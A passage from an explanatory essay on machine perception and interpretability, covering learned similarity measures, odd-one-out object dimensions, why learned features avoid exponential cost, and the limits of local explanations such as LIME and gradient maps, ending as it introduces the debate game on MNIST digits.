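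The group's learned measure, LPIPS, passes both patches through a network already trained to classify photographs. At each position in several layers, it scales each patch's list of feature values to length 1. It then subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the squares. The version based on AlexNet, a network of the kind that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has only 1,152 weights fitted to people's choices.

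LPIPS matched people's judgments 69.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 63.1% for SSIM. Guessing would give 50%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so LPIPS closed about 60% of the gap between pixel distance and people. The same kind of network with random weights scored 64.3%, so most of the improvement came from the network's training rather than its layout.

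The test put SSIM at a disadvantage, because Wang's group did not design it for images that shift or warp. Hand-designed formulas do better on noise, blur and compression. On TID2013, a collection of images damaged mostly in these ways, a later hand-designed index called FSIM matched human quality ratings slightly better than LPIPS did, with rank correlations of 0.851 and 0.838.

Fu, Tamir and colleagues report these correlations in *DreamSim* (2023), but they were mainly interested in larger differences between whole images, such as changes in pose, layout or the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each showing a single category, and asked people which of two pictures was more like the third. They dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, and kept the 20,019 that got at least six unanimous votes.

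Fu and colleagues' measure, DreamSim, combines features from three large vision networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP). They adjusted less than 1% of the networks' parameters to fit 80% of the sets, and used another 10% for the final test.

| Measure | Altered patches (Zhang and colleagues) | Generated images (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
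| LPIPS | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DreamSim | Similar to LPIPS | 96.2% |
| People | 73.9% | 100%, by selection |

The two columns use different scales, because Zhang and colleagues kept the examples on which people disagreed. DreamSim's 96.2% covers only the one-fifth of sets where the answer was obvious to everyone, so it doesn't mean that the problem of similarity is nearly solved. But SSIM did little better than guessing on those sets, while the three networks' combined features reached 90.8% before any adjustment.

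DreamSim gives more evidence that distances can work in many dimensions. It compares lists of 1,792 numbers, and keeping only the 512 directions along which they vary most lowers its score by half a percentage point.

Fitting a similarity measure to one kind of judgment can make it worse at another. Fu and colleagues found that tuning on their generated images improved agreement with people on altered patches but reduced it on THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, where people compare different kinds of thing. This fits Goodman's view that similarity depends on which properties are being compared. A person may compare two pictures of a husky by pose and colour, but is more likely to compare a husky with a kettle by what they are.

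### Odd one out

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, used THINGS to infer features from people's similarity judgments. They showed people photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They did not specify in what respect to compare the objects, and the third object changed from trial to trial, so each pair appeared in many contexts.

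The model gives every object a list of non-negative numbers. To get the similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>* of two objects, it multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The probability that object *k* is the odd one out is then

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose a husky and a wolf each score 2 on "animal-related" and 0 on "vehicle-related", while a sledge scores 0 and 2. The husky and the wolf have a similarity of 4, and the other two pairs have 0, so the sledge is the odd one out with a probability of about 96%.

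Nobody chose the entries in advance; a program started with random numbers and adjusted them to fit about 1.46 million human choices, with a penalty that pushed unneeded entries to zero. The result was 49 dimensions for 1,854 objects. There are more than a billion ways to choose three of these objects, but about 91,000 numbers are enough to make a prediction for any such set. The model correctly predicted 64.6% of individual choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and differences between people limited any model to about 67%.

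Most of the dimensions are easy to name. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, which describes an earlier version of the model, reports dimensions for what kind of thing an object is, what it is used for and how it looks. Hebart and colleagues also found that people could accurately rate objects on the dimensions, and that such ratings could produce similarity estimates without further odd-one-out choices.

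Other studies have found similarly few dimensions. A later THINGS model, fitted to 4.7 million choices, has 66. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the method to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

These lists depend on the objects and the question. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, notes that the original study covered only concrete concepts. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an odd-one-out experiment that assigned separate groups to judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them. The researchers built a different similarity model from each group's answers.

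In 2025 Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the odd-one-out method to an image classifier and found that its dimensions were mostly visual, while the human dimensions were mostly about meaning. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to reduce such differences in a *Nature* paper the same year. They adjusted a large vision network to fit the THINGS choices, used it to simulate human choices about many more photographs, and trained other networks on the results. The retrained networks agreed better with people on both fine and broad distinctions, and learned new categories better from a few examples.

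A few dozen numbers per object can thus summarise a great many similarity judgments, and comparing two lists takes only multiplication and addition. But the original model has no way to compute the list from pixels. It stores one list per object, based on one photograph, so a model fitted to a red apple provides no list for a green one. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes how researchers filled this gap for the 66-dimensional version. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to predict all 66 numbers for each new photograph, instead of writing a formula for "round" or "animal-related".

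## How learned features avoid the exponential cost

CLIP learned its features from a finite set of images and captions, although the worst-case bounds require more examples than there are atoms in the universe. Those bounds cover every function with a given degree of smoothness, on inputs that fill the whole space. A learner can do better only if real images, or people's judgments about them, have more structure than the bounds assume. Researchers have looked for this structure in the number of ways images vary, the size of the patterns that matter, and the steps that lead from pixels to a judgment.

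### Fewer directions than pixels

The distances between neighbouring images give an estimate of their intrinsic dimension. If examples lie evenly along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it takes in four times as many, and in *m* dimensions 2<sup>*m*</sup> times as many. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this idea into a formula in 2005, and Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied it to collections of images. If the *k* nearest neighbours of an image are at distances *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>k</sub>*, from nearest to farthest, the estimated dimension around it is

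$$m=\frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\cdots+\ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10, the natural logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are about 0.22 and 0.11, and the estimated dimension is 2 divided by their sum, or about 6. Pope and colleagues combined such estimates over whole collections, using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
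|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so the researchers checked the method on artificial images. An image generator produced pictures of basenji dogs, each from a list of 128 numbers. When the researchers held all but ten of the numbers fixed, the estimated dimension settled near ten.

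They then trained networks to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. With more free numbers in the generator, the networks needed more examples to reach the same error. Resizing the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. This second test was easy, because enlarging the pictures only repeats existing pixels, but it does separate the effect of pixel count from the effect of variation.

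Other methods give much higher figures. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) used an estimator based on diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise, and put MNIST at about 97 dimensions, or 30 after shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels. Both 13 and 97 are far below 784, but halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes about 8,000 times as many examples in 13 dimensions and more than 10<sup>29</sup> times as many in 97.

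Learning curves avoid this problem because they directly measure how error falls as examples are added. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart trained kernel methods on growing numbers of images to separate odd MNIST digits from even ones, or one half of the CIFAR-10 categories from the other. The error fell roughly as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples and β was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. If we know only that the function has no sudden jumps in value, the best guarantee is β = 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. That is 1/784 for MNIST and 1/3,072 for CIFAR-10. Halving the error took about 6 times as many digits or 1,000 times as many photographs, whereas the guaranteed rate would require 2<sup>784</sup> and 2<sup>3072</sup> times as many.

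A very smooth function could also produce such fast learning. In Spigler and colleagues' theory, β is roughly 2*s*/*d* for a function with *s* continuous derivatives, so an exponent of 0.4 in 784 dimensions would require about 157 derivatives. They thought this unrealistic. They estimated the effective dimension of the data from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as examples are added, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. In those dimensions, two or three derivatives are enough.

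All of these curves come from methods that compare an image with stored examples and learn no features. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes learning easier for these local methods too, so it cannot explain why networks outperform them. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and adds that the dimension of photographs is still too high. It uses a value of about 50 for ImageNet. At that dimension, halving the distance between neighbours would take about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many images, and ImageNet has only about ten million. Yet the best networks have exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 on ImageNet, which means that their error halves with 4 to 10 times as many photographs.

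### A small convolutional network

Convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, have two assumptions about pictures built into their layout. Each filter covers a small patch, and the network uses the same filter at every position. Bengio and LeCun describe a small example, LeNet-5, which reads handwritten digits. The 28 by 28 image sits in the middle of a 32 by 32 frame and passes through the network's layers.

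| Layer | Output | Part of the frame that affects one output value |
|---|---|---|
| First filters | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| First pooling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 6 × 6 pixels |
| Second filters | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 14 × 14 pixels |
| Second pooling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Third filters | 100 single values | The whole frame |
| Output | 10 digit scores | The whole frame |

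A first-layer filter has 25 weights. At each position, the network multiplies them by the 25 pixels underneath, adds up the products and a constant offset, and squeezes the total into a range from −1 to 1. A filter with positive weights in its middle rows and negative ones above and below gives a high value on a thin horizontal bar, like the top of a 7. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce errors in the final scores, and filters of this kind can emerge without anyone designing them if they help reduce those errors.

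Pooling replaces each 2 by 2 square of a map with its average or maximum. In the earlier example, sliding the 7 two pixels to the right changed 72 pixels. The same slide shifts the first maps by two places, but the shift shrinks to one place after the first pooling and half a place after the second. The remaining layers still have to learn to ignore that half-place shift, but this is far less work than storing the digit in every position.

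The six filters have 26 parameters each, counting the offset, for a total of 156. If each of the 4,704 values in the first maps had its own weight for every pixel of the frame, the layer would have about 4.8 million parameters. Limiting each value to a 5 by 5 patch accounts for most of the reduction, bringing the count down to about 122,000, and sharing the weights across positions brings it down to 156.

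Having fewer parameters does not guarantee faster learning, so Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, compared the two assumptions in an artificial setting. A "teacher" function takes a sequence of *d* numbers, applies a random function to each patch of *t* neighbouring numbers and adds up the results. A "student" tries to learn the function from examples, with patches of its own of size *s*. As long as the student's patches are at least as large as the teacher's, and under a mild condition on smoothness, the student's error falls with exponent

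$$\beta=\frac{\alpha_t}{s},$$

where α<sub>*t*</sub> describes how smooth the teacher's functions are. The input dimension *d* does not appear. Suppose α<sub>*t*</sub> is 3, the value for random networks that replace negative numbers with zero. A student with patches of five numbers has an exponent of 0.6 and halves its error with about three times as many examples, whether the sequence has 20 numbers or 2,000. A student that treats a sequence of 100 numbers as a single patch has an exponent of 0.03 and needs about ten billion times as many.

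Students had the same exponent whether or not they used the same function at every position. Sharing weights might still reduce the error by a fixed factor, but in this setting only the small patches remove the dependence on *d*.

Favero and colleagues derived the formula with heuristic methods from statistical physics, confirmed it in simulations, and proved a similar result for a slightly different learning procedure. Their student models are kernel methods, which do not learn features as LeNet-5 does. The teacher's task is also simpler than recognizing what is in a photograph, because the teacher sums over patches and ignores how they relate to one another. When it applies the same function at every position, two ears and a muzzle give the same total in any arrangement, but a husky's ears have to be above its muzzle.

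### Building a function in small steps

A network with several layers can represent such relations by combining small patches into larger ones. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition. A function of *d* inputs is compositionally sparse if it combines simpler functions, each of which depends on at most a small, fixed number of quantities, and the number of these functions grows no faster than some power of *d*. Parity is compositionally sparse because a program can compute it by combining the pixels two at a time.

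In 2017 Tomaso Poggio and colleagues compared how many parameters different networks need to approximate such a function with an error of at most ε. In Danhofer and colleagues' informal restatement, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of

$$\epsilon^{-d}$$

parameters in the worst case, while a deep network whose connections match the structure of the function needs on the order of

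$$d\,\epsilon^{-2}.$$

In the deep network's parameter count, the dimension is a multiplying factor rather than an exponent. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs 100 million parameters and the deep one needs 800, ignoring constant factors.

A tree with eight inputs shows where the saving comes from. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a short note with the language model GPT-5 listed as co-author, uses the function

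$$f=\big((x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)\big)\big((x_5x_6)(x_7x_8)\big).$$

We can compute the product of eight inputs by multiplying them in pairs, multiplying the four results in pairs, and then multiplying the last two, which takes seven multiplications. Suppose we store the function in tables, as Bellman did, with ten levels for every quantity. One table for all eight inputs has 10<sup>8</sup> entries. A table for a single multiplication has 100, so seven of them have 700. Rounding errors in the early tables carry over into the later ones, so we may need finer levels, but even with 100 levels per quantity the seven tables have only 70,000 entries.

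The exponential growth remains, but it now depends on the number of inputs to a single step. In Poggio's more general formula, the exponent is that number divided by a measure of the step's smoothness. If 50 quantities interact irregularly in one step, breaking up the rest of the function does not help with that step.

### Toys on cluttered backgrounds

Bengio and LeCun compared local and layered methods on NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. A pair of cameras recorded each toy from 162 angles under six kinds of lighting. The programs trained on 25 of the toys and had to classify the other 25. A harder version varied the toys' position, size, tilt and brightness, set them against cluttered backgrounds with other toys near the edges, and added a sixth category for pictures with no toy in the middle.

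| Method | Error, plain background | Error, cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian support vector machine on pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Gaussian support vector machine on the network's features | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Most pixels in the cluttered pictures show the background, so two pictures can be close in pixel distance because their backgrounds are similar. The last row is the most informative because it uses the same kind of machine as the first, but with 100 learned features in place of 23,328 pixel values. The error fell from 43.3% to 5.9%. Comparing pictures with stored examples works well once the features leave out most of the irrelevant information.

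The experiment reports no results for hand-designed features such as histograms of gradients, so it shows that learned features beat raw pixels, but not that they beat the best hand-designed features. The network also differs from the support vector machine in having small patches, shared weights and several layers, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

### The random hierarchy model

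Cagnetta and colleagues isolated the effect of composition by inventing a data set in which nothing else could help a learner. In their random hierarchy model, each category can appear as any of *m* different groups of high-level features, just as a picture of a husky might show a head and a body or a body and a tail. Each of those features can in turn appear as any of *m* groups of lower-level features, and so on for *L* levels. The researchers choose these groups at random and call those that stand for the same feature "synonyms".

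With groups of two and three levels, an input has eight features, as in the tree of multiplications. If there are ten categories, ten possible values for each feature and ten synonyms for each group, there are 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the categories from about

$$n_c\,m^L$$

examples, where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of categories. That is 10,000 in this case. A fourth level raises the number of possible inputs to 10<sup>16</sup>, but the number of examples only to 100,000.

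Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse. In tests on small trees, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone did not help. For deep networks trained in a way that leaves their features almost unchanged, the number of examples needed also grew exponentially, even when their layout matched the tree.

The networks succeed by finding the synonyms. All the groups that stand for "head" occur equally often with any given category, so a network can learn to group them without a label for "head". With too few examples, chance variation hides this pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that it becomes detectable at about *n<sub>c</sub>m<sup>L</sup>* examples. When they swapped synonyms in the inputs, the networks' second layer stopped changing in response at about the same number of examples. Once a network treats synonyms alike,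 it can replace each pair of features with one symbol. Repeating this step reduces an input of eight features to four symbols, then two, and finally the category.

Low intrinsic dimension cannot explain this success, because with these settings every possible sequence of features occurs. Smoothness cannot explain it either, because changing a single feature can change the category. However, the model is simpler than real images, since a group of features never has two meanings and every part has a fixed place. In a photograph, a dark patch may be a nose or a shadow, and it may appear anywhere.

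### Efficient to compute but hard to learn

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. A calculation is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The proof relies on the fact that a circuit of simple gates can do any such calculation, with only a few inputs to each gate and a number of gates that also grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

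They regard this breadth as a strength, because it makes the property likely to hold for any task that networks now perform. But it also means the property explains little about perception in particular. If an efficient program can recognise a husky, the classification "husky" is compositionally sparse, but so is the output of a good cipher, which nobody expects a network to learn from examples of that output.

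A 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which Danhofer and colleagues restate, makes the point about ciphers precise. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, then there are families of small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, whatever form its answer takes. As with the learner that prefers short programs, the obstacle is the search, not the number of examples.

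Parity can be computed in simple two-input steps, but if the pixels are random, any 783 of the 784 give no information about the answer. A learner therefore cannot use the kind of partial clue that reveals synonyms in the random hierarchy model. Perception seems easier in this respect, since finding an ear in a picture makes "husky" more likely than "kettle".

Training deep networks was difficult in practice too. Bengio and LeCun wrote in 2007 that, until recently, deep networks had usually done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. Convolutional networks were the main exception. Bengio and LeCun had no definite explanation for this, but suspected that the tight restrictions on these networks' weights helped.

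Until recently, many of the guarantees for learning compositional functions applied only to networks with fewer parameters than examples. The 2012 ImageNet winner had about 50 times as many parameters as training photographs. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to such networks by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. They essentially take the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then multiply the results for all layers. If this product stays below a limit, the layers can be any width. The number of examples needed then grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the individual steps rather than to the whole function.

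This removes one mismatch between the theory and the networks people use, but it does not solve the problem of search. Danhofer and colleagues leave open which compositional functions networks can learn from data, and whether ordinary training finds the right steps without further help. They do show that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function one step at a time if it has a set of training examples for each intermediate function.

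### Why learning overtook rule writing

Hand-written programs can use composition too. Dalal and Triggs's person detector and the early speech recognisers built their outputs from intermediate results. Such programs could avoid exponential cost as a network does, if their programmers chose the right intermediate functions.

The people writing rules often did not know what those functions were. Lamel, for instance, could not specify how to find the second formant, or how expert readers weighed one clue against another. A network's designer does not have to answer such questions. Training starts from errors in the network's final output and works back through the layers, adjusting each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. People therefore only have to supply labels for the final output, which they find easy to give.

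This explanation fits the history well, but a popular alternative puts more weight on computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, make small short-term gains, and then lose to general methods that make better use of ever cheaper computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He cites the US speech project of the 1970s as a victory for statistical methods, but this is too simple a description of the project's Harpy system, because people wrote its grammar and pronunciations by hand.

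The NORB results show that computing power and data are not enough. The support vector machine and the convolutional network had the same 291,600 training pairs. The support vector machine trained for the equivalent of about 10,900 minutes on a single one-gigahertz processor and still got 43.3% of the cluttered pictures wrong. The convolutional network got 16.4% wrong after 420 minutes and 7.2% after 5,880.

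A good layout was not enough either, since LeCun and colleagues published a convolutional network for reading handwritten postcodes in 1989, 23 years before such a network won the ImageNet contest. The 2012 network was much larger and used far more labelled data and computing power. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Layered networks could use more data and computation because they could learn intermediate functions, while hand-written systems gained less because people had to work out each new function.

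People still specify parts of a learned system by hand. Bengio and LeCun list the representation of the data, the layout of the network, and the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In their network for NORB, people chose the filter sizes, 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 pixels, and which maps would combine the views from the two cameras. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep the ideas of convolution and certain invariances. These choices apply to many tasks and take little code to write down, whereas a rule about formants does not help recognise trucks.

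People also supply knowledge by altering the training examples, which is called data augmentation. On MNIST, a plain network with 800 hidden units, whose design made no use of the fact that its inputs were images, had an error rate of 1.6%. Adding elastically distorted copies of the digits to its training set reduced this to 0.7%, and the best convolutional networks trained on such copies reached about 0.4%. Adding the copies amounts to stating a rule that a slightly bent 7 is still a 7. The rule specifies which changes to the image must not change the classification, and training has to find features that satisfy it.

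## Explaining one verdict with a simple local rule

A trained network contains no line of code that explains why it labelled a photograph "husky". People can still try to explain that one verdict by looking for a simple rule, called a local explanation, that matches the network's behaviour in a region around the photograph.

### LIME, gradient maps and Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, probably the best-known method of this kind. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that the sum can use only a limited number of patches. The user then sees only the highest-weighted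 patches of the picture.

Suppose a picture of a husky has just three patches, the head, the body and a sledge harness. The network gives "husky" a score of 0.9 if both the head and the harness are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. There are eight possible copies, and if they all count equally, the best-fitting sum is

$$\text{score}\approx -0.1+0.4\times\text{head}+0.4\times\text{harness},$$

where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME would highlight the head and the harness, which are the right patches. But the sum gives 0.3 for the head alone, where the network gives 0.1, and it hides the fact that neither patch has any effect without the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists this kind of mismatch as a drawback of the method, along with the cost of fitting a new sum for every image.

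LIME can still expose a crude mistake. Ribeiro's group trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 students ten of its verdicts, including a husky on snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

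The explanation also depends on how the program divides the picture. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four ways of doing this on biological images and found that the highlighted parts varied strongly. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked as relevant. An explanation can disagree with a person and still be faithful, because the network may use something a person would not. But the explanation should not change with how the picture is divided, because that step has nothing to do with the network.

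Gradient saliency maps score individual pixels instead of patches. For every number in the image, the program calculates how fast the "husky" score would change if that number changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, produces all of these rates. The program usually shows the largest rate at each pixel as brightness. The rule is a linear formula that holds only for tiny changes. If either of a husky's ears is enough for a full score, a slight change to one ear makes no difference, so both ears stay dark on the map, even though erasing both would change the verdict. The maps also tend to look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image.

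Anchors, which the inventors of LIME proposed in 2018, looks for a condition that is enough to determine the verdict. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines two measures of such a condition's quality. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the same verdict, and coverage is the share of all inputs that meet it. For images, Anchors keeps some patches and fills the rest with parts of other pictures. In the husky example, if each patch is kept half the time and replacing a patch has the same effect as greying it out, keeping the head gives a precision of only 50%. Keeping both the head and the harness raises precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. Anchors would therefore show that the verdict depends on the two patches in combination, which LIME's weights do not show.

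| Method | Changes to the picture | Simple rule | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Grey patches | Weighted sum of visible patches | The patches with the largest weights |
| Gradient map | Tiny changes to pixel values | Linear formula in the pixel values | A brightness for every pixel |
| Anchors | Patches from other pictures | "With these patches, the verdict stays the same" | The patches that are enough |

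### Randomised networks and impossible guarantees

An edge detector would outline a husky without using the network at all, so a map that outlines the husky may look convincing without explaining the network's verdict. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its verdict should change.

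Plain gradient maps changed when the network's upper layers were randomized, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still produced nearly the same picture, so its sharp outlines evidently came mostly from the image and the lowest layers. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and again concluded that some popular methods were unsuitable for explaining what a network had learned.

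Later work questioned how much these tests prove. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task influenced the results. If a picture contains one prominent object, for example, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong after the layers above them become random, so even a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score well on the test. A map that changes a lot may therefore still be useless, and when a map hardly changes, the reason still has to be found.

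In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit for methods that give each input feature a number and meet two conditions. First, the numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. Second, when two models are added together, each feature's number must be the sum of its numbers for the two models. Both conditions are met by SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

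The difficulty appears even with one input. Suppose a model's output is 0 for a black pixel and 1 for the pixel's actual brightness. The first condition forces the method to give the pixel a value of 1. But the output may have risen steadily to 1, in which case making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output, or it may have risen to 1.5 and then fallen back, in which case the same change lowers it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models with many inputs, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in brightness raises or lowers the output.

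The theorem doesn't show that these methods fail on every network, and it doesn't cover plain gradients, whose values need not add up to the required difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether a brighter pixel raises the score, one can brighten the pixel and run the model again.

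### Checking explanations from outside

That advice assumes access to the model. Companies that use a model to screen job applicants may give each applicant a decision and an explanation but refuse to share the model, and they have a reason to make the explanations look good. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to cheat. LIME tests a model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest company can build a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on artificial ones.

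Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases an outsider would need to detect false explanations. They treat an explanation for an input *x* as a region *R<sub>x</sub>* around it and a simple classifier *g<sub>x</sub>* that is supposed to match the model *f* there. For a new input *x′* drawn from the data, they define

$$\text{local loss}=P\left[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\right],\qquad \text{local mass}=P\left[x'\in R_x\right].$$

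If the region around a husky photograph contains 1% of the photographs a network receives, and the simple rule gives the wrong verdict for a tenth of those, the local mass is 0.01 and the local loss is 0.1. The locality of an explainer, written λ, is the smallest local mass of any of its explanations, so a small value means that at least one explanation is very narrow. A region that contains only *x* has no loss but explains nothing. If the region grows to cover every input, *g<sub>x</sub>* becomes a replacement for the whole model.

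The auditor receives *n* random inputs with the model's verdicts and explanations, cannot ask about any others, and must estimate the share of inputs whose local loss exceeds a chosen limit. A simple way is to split the inputs into two groups and use the second to test the explanations for the first. This works if enough test inputs fall inside each explanation's region. Of *n* inputs, an average of λ*n* fall inside a region with local mass λ. With 10,000 inputs, about ten fall inside a region with a mass of 0.001, but almost certainly none fall inside a region with a mass of one in a billion.

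Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this procedure needs a number of inputs roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that no auditor can do much better in general. For any auditing method and almost any data distribution, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the auditor has at least a one in three chance of a wrong estimate whenever

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

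Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. The proof constructs models for which a handful of test inputs in a region gives no information about whether the region's explanation is good. For these models, an auditor can't make up for having only one or two test inputs per region by combining evidence from many regions.

This is a worst-case result, so some explainers with the same locality may be easier to audit. The proven threshold is also lower than 1/λ suggests. With a locality of one in a billion and tolerances of 0.01, the proof's explicit constants guarantee failure only up to about 70,000 inputs, although an audit may actually need many more. Passing such an audit would not make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can match the model closely and still mislead people.

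### Three concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a constructed example to show how small λ can be in practice. The data are split equally among three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions with slightly different radii. The model gives one verdict on the middle sphere and the opposite verdict on the inner and outer ones. An explainer has to describe the model near a point on the outer sphere, using a flat boundary inside a ball around that point, which is roughly what a gradient map provides.

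If the ball is large, the flat boundary cannot follow the curve of the spheres, and the explanation misclassifies many points. If the ball is small enough for a flat boundary to work, it contains hardly any data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most

$$3^{1-d}.$$

In 20 dimensions that is less than one in a billion, and every further dimension divides it by three. For the 784 dimensions of a small digit image, it is below 10<sup>−373</sup>.

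Yet a very short program can reproduce this model's verdicts on all the data by measuring each point's distance from the centre and checking whether it matches the middle sphere's radius. The exponential growth comes from requiring flat rules in small balls. A rule that computes the right intermediate quantity avoids this growth, as it does with parity.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of natural images to be similarly narrow, but they did not measure this. They say a SmoothGrad map is so specific to its photograph that they would hardly expect the implied linear rule to work on another photograph, and they think the same of LIME. Anchors is designed to find large regions for tables of data, but for images it counts composites of several pictures, which look little like real photographs. Such a region probably contains only a tiny share of real photographs. Bhattacharjee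 and von Luxburg's definitions do not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region.

The theorem also does not apply to an auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs. Yadav and colleagues study this case, assuming that the provider answers truthfully. To find out whether a model for reading X-rays responds to pen marks, the auditor can submit pairs of images that differ only in the marks. If at least 1% of such pairs get different verdicts, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one. The number of pairs needed does not depend on the model or the number of pixels.

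Explanations can make the auditor's job even easier. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input with the opposite verdict, and for a linear model, one is enough. The shortest way across a flat boundary changes only the features with non-zero weight, so if the feature in question stays the same, the model does not use it. Anchors don't help the auditor in the worst case, but typical anchors considerably reduced the number of questions in Yadav and colleagues' experiments.

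### Six pixels and two opponents

Audits of this kind test whether a rule holds throughout a region. Settling a dispute about one image can take much less evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested this with a game on MNIST digits. Two players see the whole image, which is hidden from the judge. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. After stating their digits, they take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, for a total of four or six. The judge decides which digit fits the revealed pixels better.

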